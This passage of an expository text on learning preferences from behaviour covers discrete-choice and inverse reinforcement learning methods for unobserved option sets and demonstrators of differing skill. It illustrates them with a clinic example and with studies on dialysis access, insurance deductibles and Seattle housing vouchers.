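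Nobody knows these women's true tastes, so the differences between the rows show how much the assumption matters but not which row is right. Statistical tests favour the smaller sets. For 83% of the women, the price effects in the first two rows differed significantly at the 1% level. But even a year may be too long, because dropping the oldest month changed the price effect significantly for 42% of the women. The tests assume that the softmax model fits each woman and that the smallest set contains nothing she failed to consider.

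Cancelling out option sets does not estimate who has which options, so some forecasts become ranges. Suppose a car owner's record shows visits to F and N, and the researcher does not know whether the owner can also reach clinic M, which is worth half a unit more than N. The forecast share for F is 73% if the owner cannot reach M and 51% if they can.

### Learning option sets from repeated choices

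Longer records can reveal the option sets. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) assume that a person's option set stays fixed and that, given this set, their choices in different periods are independent. The population is then a mixture of groups, like the latent types in clustering methods, except that an option set defines each group.

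Their argument starts with a table of first choices against second choices. If everyone has the same option set and the same tastes, the first choice does not help predict the second, and the table has rank 1. Each further option set adds one to the rank if the groups' choice patterns differ enough. The two explanations of F's 37% share therefore give tables of different rank. If half of the district has no car, the proportion of people who go to F twice is 0.267, the proportion who go to N twice is 0.536, and the proportion who visit both clinics is 0.098 for each order. The determinant is $0.267\times0.536-0.098^2\approx0.134$, so the rank is 2. If everyone mildly prefers N, the determinant is zero and the rank is 1.

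The rank gives the number of groups. To identify them, the researcher again needs a third choice from each person. Splitting the table by that choice gives parts that contain the same groups in different proportions, and only the true groups fit every part.

Three choices per person are enough if the option sets are nested. Aguiar and Kashaev give the example of people choosing restaurants, some of whom can only walk while others have a bicycle or a car. A cyclist can reach everything a pedestrian can, and a driver can reach everything a cyclist can. If the researcher allows every possible combination of $J$ options, $2J+1$ choices per person are enough, or eleven for five options.

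The method assumes that everyone sometimes chooses every option they have, so if a group never visits F, its members must be unable to get there. Aguiar and Kashaev begin by treating an estimated probability below 1% as zero. A softmax chooser who prefers N to F by five units goes to F in 0.7% of months, so this rule would classify them as having no access to F.

They applied the method to American households' purchases of breakfast cereal, with five options. Option sets varied widely between households, and ignoring this variation biased the estimates of how demand responds to price. Households with different option sets also chose differently among the cereals they had in common. The computation took less than a minute with five options, but about six hours with ten.

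Unlike sufficient sets, the method allows any relationship between tastes and access. But it estimates tastes separately for each option set, which limits its use for forecasting. The district can use it to learn how many people have no access to F and how often everyone else goes there. Predicting what people with only N would do if they had a bus line still requires either shared tastes or an event that changes access but not tastes.

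### Two kinds of outside variation

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that a variable affects one part of a model and has no direct effect on another. *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2025) uses two exclusion restrictions to study kidney dialysis in California. Patients need several hours of treatment, typically three times a week, so they prefer a centre near home. Centres have limited machines and nurses and may turn patients away. The records show where each patient was treated but not which centres refused them.

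Distance from the patient's home is the variable that affects tastes but not admission. A centre's caseload on the day the patient needs to start treatment is the variable that affects admission but not tastes. Suppose these are the shares of patients treated at one centre.

| Distance from home | Centre quiet | Centre busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 60% | 36% |
| 10 miles | 40% | 30% |

When the centre is quiet, 40% of patients would travel ten miles to it and gain admission, and another 20% would come only from nearby. When it is busy, these figures fall to 30% and 6%. The centre therefore keeps three quarters of the patients who would travel ten miles but three tenths of those who would come only from nearby, so taste and access are related in this example.

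More generally, let $u$ be the greatest distance a patient would accept and $\pi$ the highest caseload at which the centre would take them. The share treated there at distance $y$ and caseload $z$ is $s(y,z)=P(u>y,\ \pi>z)$. The share of patients whose limits lie between two distances and between two caseloads is

$$s(y,z)-s(y',z)-s(y,z')+s(y',z'),$$

with $y'>y$ and $z'>z$. In the table this is $60-40-36+30=14\%$. Repeating the calculation over many small intervals traces out the joint distribution of tastes and admission limits. Agarwal and Somaini extend the argument to many centres and prove that it works without assuming any particular form for that distribution.

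The researcher needs both variables. With only the quiet column, the researcher knows that 40% of patients stay away even when they live two miles from the centre, but not whether they dislike it or it refused them. With only the top row, the researcher cannot distinguish patients who do not want the centre from those it would refuse at any caseload. Agarwal and Somaini prove that without a variable that shifts access, a different combination of tastes and option sets produces exactly the same market shares. The alternative is to restrict the model, for example by assuming a specific process by which people become aware of options.

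### What the dialysis estimates show

The study covers about 550 centres and more than 40,000 patients who began dialysis between 2015 and 2018. A centre's number of patients would have been a poor measure of pressure on admissions, because growing centres have both more patients and more new arrivals. Agarwal and Somaini therefore estimated a target number of patients for each centre and used the difference between the actual number and the target. Each patient above the target lengthened the time until the next admission by about 1.6%. Patients also travelled further when the centres near them were unusually full.

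In the main estimates, a patient had only a 59.1% chance of admission to their first-choice centre. A model that assumed open admission attributed the effects of this rationing to patients' tastes. It understated the appeal of chain dialysis centres, relative to the alternatives outside the model, by the equivalent of three miles of travel, and it exaggerated how much individual patients' tastes differ. It also made the largest centres appear the most desirable. Adding caseload to the model as something patients dislike did little to correct these errors.

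With 14 centres within reach, a patient could have any of 16,384 option sets. The estimation avoids checking them all by alternating between two simpler problems. The first starts from a guess at the patient's tastes, which implies that every centre they would have preferred to the one they attended must have refused them. The second starts from a guess at which centres would have accepted them, which makes their choice an ordinary choice from a known set.

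The 59.1% depends on an assumed normal distribution as well as the two exclusion restrictions. A centre's caseload typically differs from its target by about four patients, but the estimated admission limits for different patients have a standard deviation of about 37. The data therefore don't cover most of the range of these limits, and the model relies on the normal distribution there.

The exclusion restrictions could also fail. Patients might dislike crowded centres, which would make caseload part of their tastes. Agarwal and Somaini reply that a centre's deviation from target hardly predicts its deviation a year later, so patients have little reason to avoid a centre that happens to be full today. A patient without a car is a harder case, because distance may determine whether they can reach a centre at all. The model treats every centre within 50 miles as reachable if it admits the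 patient, so this patient's failure to travel would count as a strong dislike of distance.

For clinic F, distance would fail as an exclusion restriction for the same reason. A better pair of variables might be the waiting time at F, which makes the clinic less attractive but no harder to reach, and an unannounced bus strike, which makes it harder to reach but no less attractive.

### Bounds without a model of access

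A researcher without such variables can still ask which tastes are consistent with the observed choices. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone has at least $\kappa$ options, where $\kappa$ is two or more. They assume nothing about which options each person has or how those options relate to tastes.

If there are three clinics and everyone can reach at least two, nobody ever has to take the one they like least. The share of visits to N therefore cannot exceed the share of occasions on which N is not a person's last choice. In general, with $J$ options, a person always ends up with one of their best $J-\kappa+1$. For every group $K$ of fewer than $\kappa$ options, this gives

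$$P(\text{choice is in }K)\le P(\text{at least one of the best }J-\kappa+1\text{ options is in }K).$$

The right-hand side depends only on tastes, so the researcher can calculate it for any candidate tastes and discard those that violate an inequality. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that for each candidate that remains, some pattern of option sets would produce the observed choices, so the researcher cannot rule out any more candidates from those choices alone.

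Suppose clinics F, M and N are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and that half of the district can reach all three while the other half can reach only M and N. Their shares of visits are 25%, 47% and 28%. A learner that knows M is worth halfway between F and N, but assumes everyone can reach F, estimates that F is worth 0.09 less than N. Under the inequalities, the value of F minus the value of N is between −2.4 and 2.1. This range contains the true value of 1, but it includes both negative and positive values, so it does not establish which of the two clinics people prefer.

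With $\kappa=1$, the inequalities rule out nothing, since each person might have had only the option they chose, as people who can reach only N do. Barseghyan and colleagues note that an upper limit on the share of people with a single option is enough for the inequalities to rule out some possibilities. Suppose the researcher knows that everyone in the original two-clinic district can reach N and that at most half can reach only N. If everyone could reach both clinics, F's share would then be between 37% and 87%. The upper end is above F's 73% share among car owners because people without cars might like F even more.

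Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to data on how American households chose deductibles for car collision insurance. The deductible is the part of a claim that the household pays, and a higher one comes with a lower premium. The researchers knew every deductible on the insurer's list but not which ones each household had considered. An agent may have quoted only some of them, or a household may have dismissed the high ones because it had no savings to cover them.

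More than three in four households made choices that could be explained only by a restricted option set. The data fitted a standard model of risk-taking in which people are only slightly risk-averse and at least a quarter are effectively risk-neutral. Earlier studies had often reported implausibly strong risk aversion. If a researcher assumes that a household rejected a high deductible it never considered, the household will look more risk-averse than it is.

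The three-in-four figure assumes that standard model, expected utility theory. Other economists have responded to the same puzzle by changing the theory of how people evaluate risks, while still assuming that people considered every option. The households' choices are therefore evidence that either expected utility theory or the assumption of full consideration is wrong, or both. We need direct data on what people considered to tell which.

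### When the option sets are known but tastes vary

Even complete records of everyone's options may leave the distribution of tastes uncertain. For example, suppose two towns have the same four clinics, A, B, C and D. In each town, half of the people rank the clinics one way and half rank them another.

| | First half, best to worst | Second half, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
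| Town 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

Suppose people's budgets or transport give them different option sets, and these sets are unrelated to their tastes. In both towns, half of the people who can choose only between A and B choose A, and half of those who can choose only between C and D choose C. The towns also have the same choice shares for every other option set, so no variation in options between people can distinguish the towns.

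The towns differ in which tastes occur together in the same person. If A and B both close, the people who used to go to A move to C in Town 1 and to D in Town 2. This difference matters to a planner who wants to send patients' files ahead, but not to one who needs only the total number of visits. The data don't show how the *same* people choose from different sets. A sample with one budget per person can't show this, however widely budgets vary between people. The problem does not arise if everyone shares one reward and follows the softmax rule.

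### From single choices to sequences

These methods mostly treat each choice in isolation. But when choices affect later situations, an unavailable option can affect what a person chooses even before the point where they would have used it.

Averaging over option sets extends most directly from single choices to whole paths. The researcher replaces the probability of a choice with the probability of a path, given a reward and an option set. The earlier model with one reward and several option sets, which recovered the taste for F from two visits per person, is an example of this method. However, the learner has to solve a separate decision problem for each option set under every candidate reward. If any of ten actions might be missing, there are 1,023 non-empty sets to solve for each reward.

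Cancelling out option sets generally fails. Suppose a visit to M is worth 0.5 and brings a referral that lets the patient choose between F and N next month. A visit to N is worth nothing and brings no referral, so the patient can only return to N next month. The patient then leaves the district, and $\gamma=0.9$. The referral is useless to a person without a car, who chooses M over N 62% of the time. A car owner values next month's choice at $\log(e^1+e^0)=1.31$, so M has an advantage of $0.5+0.9\times1.31=1.68$ and the car owner chooses it 84% of the time. A learner that ignored the referral's effect on next month's options would infer that car owners like M more than three times as much as people without cars do.

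Aguiar and Kashaev extend their result to people whose choices depend on what they chose last time, which requires at least five choices per person instead of three. The extension gives a separate set of choice probabilities for each option set, given the previous choice. If the previous choice is all that matters about a person's situation, these probabilities are a policy for each group. A learner that also knew the dynamics could use these policies in the equations that combined Ana's and Ben's records, leaving out the equations for options that a group lacks.

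Outside variation becomes harder to find because people plan around changes they expect. If patients know that a centre will be less busy next month, today's caseload affects both whether the centre will take them and whether they want to start elsewhere. Agarwal and Somaini avoid much of this problem by studying only the first centre that treated each patient. About three quarters of their patients never used another. For longer sequences, the change in access has to be one that people did not foresee and that they expect to pass quickly.

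The bounds would need a new calculation for sequences of choices. For a single choice, the calculation needs only the person's ranking of the options. In a sequence, the ranking of today's actions depends on which options the person will have later, so the learner would have to work out the best plan under every permitted option set before it could rule out a reward.

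## When demonstrators differ in ability

People can have every option open to them and still choose badly. The erratic car owner goes to F in 62% of months and the steady one in 73%, although they have the same tastes and equally good cars. A learner can model lower ability in three ways. If a person's actions succeed less often, the learner can model that person with different transition dynamics, as it did for Ana and Ben. If a person picks worse actions more often, the learner can assign them a higher noise level. It can also leave the cause unspecified and assume only that the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated amount.

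### Noise shrinks preferences and limits shift them

The erratic driver's records look like those of a steady driver who likes F half as much, and the same problem arises in decisions over many steps. Behaviour depends only on the product of a person's reward and precision, $1/\lambda$. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) treat this product as the reward of someone with a noise level of 1.

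Health economists have the same problem with surveys. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that most models cannot identify the scale of the noise, so analysts set it to 1. According to *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a recent review found that most published studies of differences in health preferences did not control for differences in this scale. Some of the differences in taste those studies report may therefore be differences in noise.

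A limit changes behaviour in another way. Suppose people can reach three clinics, F, M and N, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, and only travelling to F uses fuel.

| Person | F | M | N | Log-odds of F over N | Log-odds of M over N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, enough fuel money | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Erratic ($\lambda=2$), enough fuel money | 42% | 33% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Steady, fuel money for 38% of months | 38% | 38% | 23% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

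Noise halves both log-odds. The fuel budget lowers the log-odds of F by half a unit and leaves those of M alone. If steady people with enough money show that option $j$ is worth $g_j$ more than N, then a person with noise level $\lambda$ and multiplier $\xi$ on fuel has log-odds of

$$\frac{g_j-\xi c_j}{\lambda},$$

where $c_j$ is the fuel that option $j$ uses. M uses none, so it reveals $\lambda$, and F then reveals $\xi$. Someone with log-odds of 0 for F and 0.25 for M, for example, has a noise level of 2 and a multiplier of 1.

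This test needs at least three options. With only F and N, the last two people in the table would look the same. The test also fails if the resources each option takes rise in step with its value. Suppose F took two tanks of fuel and M one. A steady driver with a multiplier of 0.25 per tank would then have log-odds of 0.5 and 0.25, the same as the erratic driver's. The test also requires that people be equally erratic about every clinic and share the reference group's tastes.

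Even when these assumptions hold, the test needs long records. An analyst would need about 430 visits by the erratic driver, or 36 years of monthly records, to show with 95% confidence that the log-odds of M are below 0.5. In practice, the analyst has to group people who are likely to be similar. *Guidance or Misdirection?* does this in a health survey. It sorts respondents into classes by taste and consistency to test whether feedback made their choices more consistent or changed their preferences.

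Large effects are easier to detect. However erratic people are, they choose the best of three clinics at least a third of the time and never choose a worse one more often. If everyone likes F best and someone goes there in only 10% of months, noise cannot fully explain it.

### Estimating each person's expertise

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, learn a good policy and everyone's ability together. They assume that each person mixes the best policy $\pi^*$ with random choice among the $k$ actions:

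$$\pi_i(a|s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a|s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{k}.$$

Demonstrator $i$'s expertise $\rho_i(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the situation $s$, since someone may be good at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming. The learner needs each demonstration labeled with who gave it, but doesn't need labels for how skilled each person is.

Expertise and policy can be hard to separate. If a person goes to F 73% of the time, they may be following the best policy perfectly, or the best policy may be to go there every time and their expertise may be 0.46. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the policy if it already knows which skills each situation requires and the situations overlap enough in those skills. It then can't lower its estimate of everyone's expertise in one situation without changing its predictions for other situations.

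The method was tested on demonstrations by six people who operated a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. The learned policy succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven subsets of the data, compared with 61.6% for the strongest method that ignored expertise. But on the full dataset, which had the widest mix of ability, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. In a test on chess endgames, the estimated expertise of five groups of players rose with their ratings, from 0.921 to 0.933, though the top two groups were almost equal.

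The method can give badly wrong results when people differ in access. In the district where half of the people have no car, the most likely explanation under this model is that always going to N is the best policy, people without cars have perfect expertise, and car owners choose at random. This is because the model infers skill from consistency, and people with only one option always choose it. With long records, this happens whenever more than about 14% of people have no car, whereas the pooled estimate favours N only above 32%.

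Beliaev and Pedarsani's later method allows for people who are wrong about the reward as well as erratic. Person $i$ has their own precision and acts on the reward $r+\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a personal error. Across 121 simulated combinations of error and precision in a gridworld, the method's policies earned on average 30.3% more than those from ordinary IRL. In a simulated moon landing with erratic and mistaken demonstrators, its policy earned 28% more than the best demonstrator, while the policy from a method without the personal terms earned 32% less than the best demonstrator.

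They acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many that maximise the likelihood. The learner could, for example, set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by their errors, so the practical version of the method penalises large errors. This works well if people's errors cancel out, as they tend to in the gridworld, where the errors came from a distribution with mean zero. The effects of a fuel budget don't cancel out, because a shortage of fuel money can only lower the apparent reward of F. As in Chen and colleagues' model, the shared reward would therefore tend to understate how much people like F.

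### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from competence

All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such an assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Someone who always goes to F may want F and choose well, want N and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and go to F out of habit. Observing the person in more environments does not show which explanation is true, because a planner can specify what the person does in each environment.

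When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A short program can turn any such pair into a policy by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn the policy into a trivial pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the best immediate reward. The program for the trivial pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that produces the policy. Adding two minus signs to the program for the true pair reverses both the planner and the reward, which describes a person who wants the opposite and acts against those wants.

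Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. One objection is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by computing what the person wants and how they plan, which would make the true pair about as simple as the trivial ones. Their argument may also prove too much, since a similar one would imply that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem because it is about as simple as the true one.

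Another reply is to accept the result and look for modest assumptions that are enough. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend this themselves, and call such assumptions normative because observations can't supply them. They think a promising approach is to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) also considers learning biases from data.

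Mistakes can even be informative if the learner models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour does not show which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that correctly models the person as an optimist can therefore infer more than it could from a rational person.

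The ambiguity between reward and access is easier to resolve than the ambiguity between reward and planner, because a researcher can check whether someone has a car but has no comparable way to observe their planner.

### Using a known shortfall

We can assume a limit on how badly someone chooses without modelling their mistakes. This normative assumption also rules out the reversed pair, because someone who strongly preferred N but always went to F would fall far short of the best behaviour.

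Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study a learner that observes one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones, and knows the most by which each worse one can fall short. Their example is a racing team with professional, test and junior drivers. If an optimal demonstrator always goes to clinic F, then F must be at least as good as clinic N. If another person always goes to N and is known to lose at most 0.3 per visit by doing so, then F can be at most 0.3 better.

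In longer problems, a frequent mistake can't lose much each time. If a junior driver takes the same bad line five times, counted with discounting, and loses at most one unit in total, each mistake loses at most 0.2. Demonstrators add no information if they behave like the optimal one, or if the limits on their losses are so loose that any behaviour would satisfy them. Poiani and colleagues also prove that the learner needs more data to use the extra information when the worse demonstrators act more randomly.

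In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues do without the optimal demonstrator. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions, since a limit on the shortfall means little if the reward can have any scale. Let $d_k$ be the occupancy measure of person $k$, and $\Phi$ the set of all occupancy measures that the environment allows. The person's shortfall under a reward $r$ is

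$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d_k)=\max_{d\in\Phi}r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k.$$

Each person rules out every reward under which their shortfall would exceed their limit $\epsilon_k$. The learner keeps the rewards that nobody rules out:

$$\mathcal R=\bigcap_k\{r:\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d_k)\le\epsilon_k\}.$$

Suppose F is better than N by 0.5 on this scale. One person goes to F in 90% of months and has a shortfall limit of 0.1. If N were better by more than 0.11, this person's shortfall would exceed that limit, so the learner rules that out. Another person goes to F in 30% of months and has a limit of 0.4, which rules out F being better by more than 0.57. The remaining possible values for F's advantage run from −0.11 to 0.57, a range that includes the true value. Neither person is optimal, and the upper bound comes from the worse one.

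Adding a new person can shrink the set of surviving rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when some surviving reward would give the new person a shortfall above their limit. They also give a simpler sufficient condition, which is that the new person's limit is below $\alpha/z$, where $\alpha$ is the share of time the new person spends on states and actions nobody has tried before and $z$ is the number already tried. The proof uses the reward that gives equal value to everything tried so far and none to anything else. Everyone observed so far is optimal under this reward, but the new person falls short by $\alpha/z$.

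Suppose everyone has gone to F or N, and a new person goes to F half the time and M the other half. The set shrinks if the new person's limit is below 0.25. If the true values of F, M and N are 1, 0.5 and 0, they become 0.67, 0.33 and 0 on Kim and colleagues' scale, so the new person's true shortfall is 0.17. Any limit of at least 0.17 but below 0.25 therefore narrows the set and keeps the true reward.

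### Two guarantees and two counterexamples

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest shortfall of the truly best behaviour $d^*$ under any surviving reward. Both guarantees assume that everyone's stated limit is correct.

One guarantee applies when some demonstrator, or a blend of several, comes close to the best behaviour. If $d$ is the blended behaviour and $\epsilon$ the same blend of their limits, the error is at most

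$$\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+\epsilon.$$

For the person who goes to F in 90% of months, this gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The actual error is 0.11, which is N's lead under the worst surviving reward.

The other guarantee does not need anyone to be nearly optimal. Take a false reward $\tilde r$ under which the best behaviour would fall short by more than $\delta$. The theorem requires a demonstrator $k$ and a reference reward $r'$ under which $d^*$ really is optimal. Under $r'$, the demonstrator's shortfall must be within $\delta$ of their limit, and the change from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ must increase the advantage of $d^*$ over $d_k$. The demonstrator's shortfall under the false reward is then

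$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d^*)+(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)+\mathrm{SubOpt}(r',d_k).$$

The first term is above $\delta$, the second is positive, and the third is at least $\epsilon_k-\delta$. Their sum exceeds $\epsilon_k$, so this demonstrator rules out $\tilde r$. If the demonstrators together rule out every such reward, the error is at most $\delta$. So people who are each good at only one part of a task can be enough, provided their limits are nearly exact.

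Kim and colleagues also prove that two common estimators can keep a constant error even when the data make the first guarantee arbitrarily tight. The proof for maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a softmax model to everyone's demonstrations, closely resembles the clinic example, with one demonstrator who nearly always takes the better of two actions and many others who always take the worse one. If one driver goes to F in 95% of months and two people without cars never go, a softmax fit with a noise level of 1 for everybody puts N ahead by 0.77. With limits of 0.05 for the driver and 1 for the others, F's lead over N can be anywhere from −0.05 to 1. A limit of 1 allows any behaviour, so the people without cars don't affect this range.

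The other counterexample concerns estimators that learn from rankings. One demonstrator always takes the best of three options, two mostly take the second-best, and one always takes the worst. The data rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth, but not against each other. The estimator puts all the reward on the second-best option because this explains two of the three comparisons well. If the data also ranked the best demonstrator above the middle two, the estimator would put all the reward on the best option.

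### Portals and arithmetic tools

In Kim and colleagues' gridworld, an agent crosses a 20 by 20 grid to a goal and can use 20 portals. Each simulated demonstrator knows between one and 20 of the portals and takes the best route possible without the others. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Intersecting sets | Maximum entropy |
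|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, each of whom knows one more portal than the last | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, who knows one portal (separate runs) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, each of whom knows a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the second row, the twentieth demonstrator knew every portal, so the data included optimal behaviour. The last row is the closest test of the second guarantee, since nobody knew more than one portal. Demonstrators who don't know a portal are like Freedman and colleagues' shopper, who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. The method therefore worked when people considered different options, as long as someone knew each one. Every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, which the researchers chose in advance.

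In the second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With the new method, the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five, and averaged 70.2%. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

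These comparisons test the use of a baseline policy as well as the intersection of sets. Many rewards remain in the intersection, including one that gives every action the same value, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. In the language-model experiment, the baseline wrote "unknown" for every tool, so the learner had direct evidence that the demonstrators' most common mistake was bad. The maximum-entropy learner had no such baseline.

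### When the shortfall is a missing car

The method measures everyone against the best behaviour in one common environment. Suppose a person without a car can reach only M and N, and always goes to M, the better of the two. On the normalised scale, M is worth 0.33 and F, the best option for someone with a car, is worth 0.67. This person therefore falls short by 0.33, the full value of having a car, despite choosing perfectly.

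If the researcher judges the person by the quality of their choices and sets the limit to zero, the learner concludes that clinic M is at least as good as clinic F. If an optimal driver always goes to F, the learner must also conclude that the two clinics are equally good. The learner has again treated a lack of access as a preference, and its guarantees no longer hold because the limit is false.

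With the correct limit of 0.33, the learner keeps the true reward as a possibility, but it does not learn from the person's choices how M compares with N. It would also keep a reward of 0.4 for F, 0.2 for M and 0.4 for N, even though the person went to M every month and could have gone to N.

A better definition would compare each person with the best they could have done from their own option set $\Phi_k$:

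$$\max_{d\in\Phi_k}r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k.$$

The person who always goes to M could then have a limit of zero, in which case their choices would show that M is at least as good as N but imply nothing about F. The choices of someone who can reach only N would correctly rule out no rewards. The learner could still intersect the sets but would have to solve a separate decision problem for each option set. Kim and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this version because they assume one environment for everyone.

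Researchers have to set the limits somehow. A racing team can use lap times, and a robotics lab can use counts of failed attempts, because both already know roughly what counts as success. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't know the limits start with loose ones and tighten them gradually, while checking how well the learned reward performs and whether it still satisfies the limits. In the clinic example, tightening the limits would push the estimate towards indifference between F and N. With a limit of 0.1 for both a driver who goes to F in 90% of months and a person who can reach only N, the reward gaps that satisfy both limits run from −0.11 to 0.1. Tighter limits narrow this range around zero but never produce a contradiction, because equal rewards satisfy any limit.

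To set a correct limit for the person who can reach only N, a health authority would need to know how much better F is than N, but that is what it hoped to learn from the records. It could much more easily find out whether the person has a car.

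## Whether people with different options share the same tastes

A health authority that knows who has a car still does not know whether people without cars share the car owners' tastes. Economists have long debated, in general terms, whether people with different options share the same tastes. In a few cases, researchers have also relaxed a limit on people's options and recorded what those people did next.

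### The case for shared tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes are stable over time and similar among people, and that economists should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They complain that an appeal to taste ends the inquiry. A researcher who assumes shared tastes keeps looking for another reason why some people choose N, and may discover that they have no cars.

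Their argument relies on a broad notion of price. In their model, a household does not value market goods for themselves. It uses them, along with time and skill, to produce the things it cares about, such as health or the enjoyment of music:

$$U=U(Z_1,\dots,Z_m),\qquad Z_i=f_i(X_i,t_i,S,Y_i).$$

Here $Z_i$ is one of the things the household cares about, $X_i$ and $t_i$ are the goods and time that go into it, $S$ is the household's skill and knowledge, and $Y_i$ covers all other inputs. Each $Z_i$ has a shadow price, the cost to this household of producing a little more of it. Two households with the same $U$ behave differently if their shadow prices differ.

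The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that people's taste for good music grows as they hear more of it. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill. Suppose an hour of music gives a practised listener two units of enjoyment and a beginner one. Both value a unit equally, but the practised listener gets it in half the time. If demand is elastic enough, the practised listener will spend more hours on music, and a learner that observes only the hours will infer a stronger taste for it.

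Habits have a similar explanation. Gathering information takes effort, so repeating an old choice is often easier than making a new one. When circumstances change permanently, young people adapt more than old people because they have more years to benefit from what they learn.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Critics can fairly object that nothing could refute it, because an unmeasured $S$ can explain any difference in behaviour, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners can turn any reward into any policy. If a car owner always goes to N, for example, perhaps they lack the knowledge to get much out of F. But a version that names the missing skill can be refuted. If people avoid F only because they don't understand its booking system, they should start going once someone shows them how it works.

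Even if the thesis is true, it does not justify pooling by itself. The thesis concerns tastes for things like health, but the clinic researcher estimates a reward for visits to F and N. Two people who value health equally may benefit differently from the same clinic, for example because only one speaks the doctors' language. Unless the learner's model includes language, it will fit a single reward to visits that are worth different amounts to different people.

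### Tastes that adapt to limits

Limits may also shape what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have unconsciously adjusted to fit what they can get. The title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen raised a related worry about measuring welfare. People who have been deprived for a long time often limit their desires to what seems possible, so a measure based on satisfied desires makes their lives look better than they are.

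Suppose ten years without a car have led someone to prefer N by one unit. A learner that assumes shared tastes will wrongly predict that this person takes the bus to F 73% of the time in the first week of bus service. A learner given the person's present taste would predict that week correctly. But an authority that planned by this taste would be treating an effect of not having a car as a reason not to provide a bus.

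Adapted tastes are hard to tell apart from the habits that Stigler and Becker describe, because in both cases the person keeps going to N after the bus arrives. A guided first visit to F may help distinguish them, since it should make a large difference to someone who lacks only knowledge and a smaller one to someone who no longer wants what F offers.

### Helping families move in Seattle

American housing vouchers pay part of a low-income family's rent in any area where a landlord will accept them. But most families with vouchers live in neighbourhoods where children from poor homes tend to have low incomes as adults. These families may prefer to be near relatives or work, or they may be unable to find a home elsewhere.

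In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in two randomised trials with 712 families in Seattle and the surrounding county. All the families had a child under 15 and had just received a voucher, worth $1,540 a month on average. In the first trial, which began in 2018, half of the families received only the standard briefing. The other half could also use a "navigator", who helped them prepare rental documents, approached landlords for them and could pay deposits and fees. Navigators spent about six hours on each family, and the service cost $2,670 per family. Families could use their vouchers anywhere, but the extra help was only for moves to "high-opportunity" areas, roughly the third of neighbourhoods where children from low-income families had gone on to earn the most.

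With the help, 53.2% of families moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% without it. The programme changed where families lived but had almost no effect on whether they found a home, since about 87% of both groups did.

Families' earlier statements about what they wanted were a poor guide to what they did.

| Family's view before the trial | Moved to a high-opportunity area without help | With help |
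|---|---|---|
| Sure they wanted to leave their neighbourhood | 18% | 57% |
| Wanted to stay, or indifferent | 14% | 49% |
| Felt good about moving to a high-opportunity area | 18% | 53% |
| Did not feel good about it | 9% | 53% |

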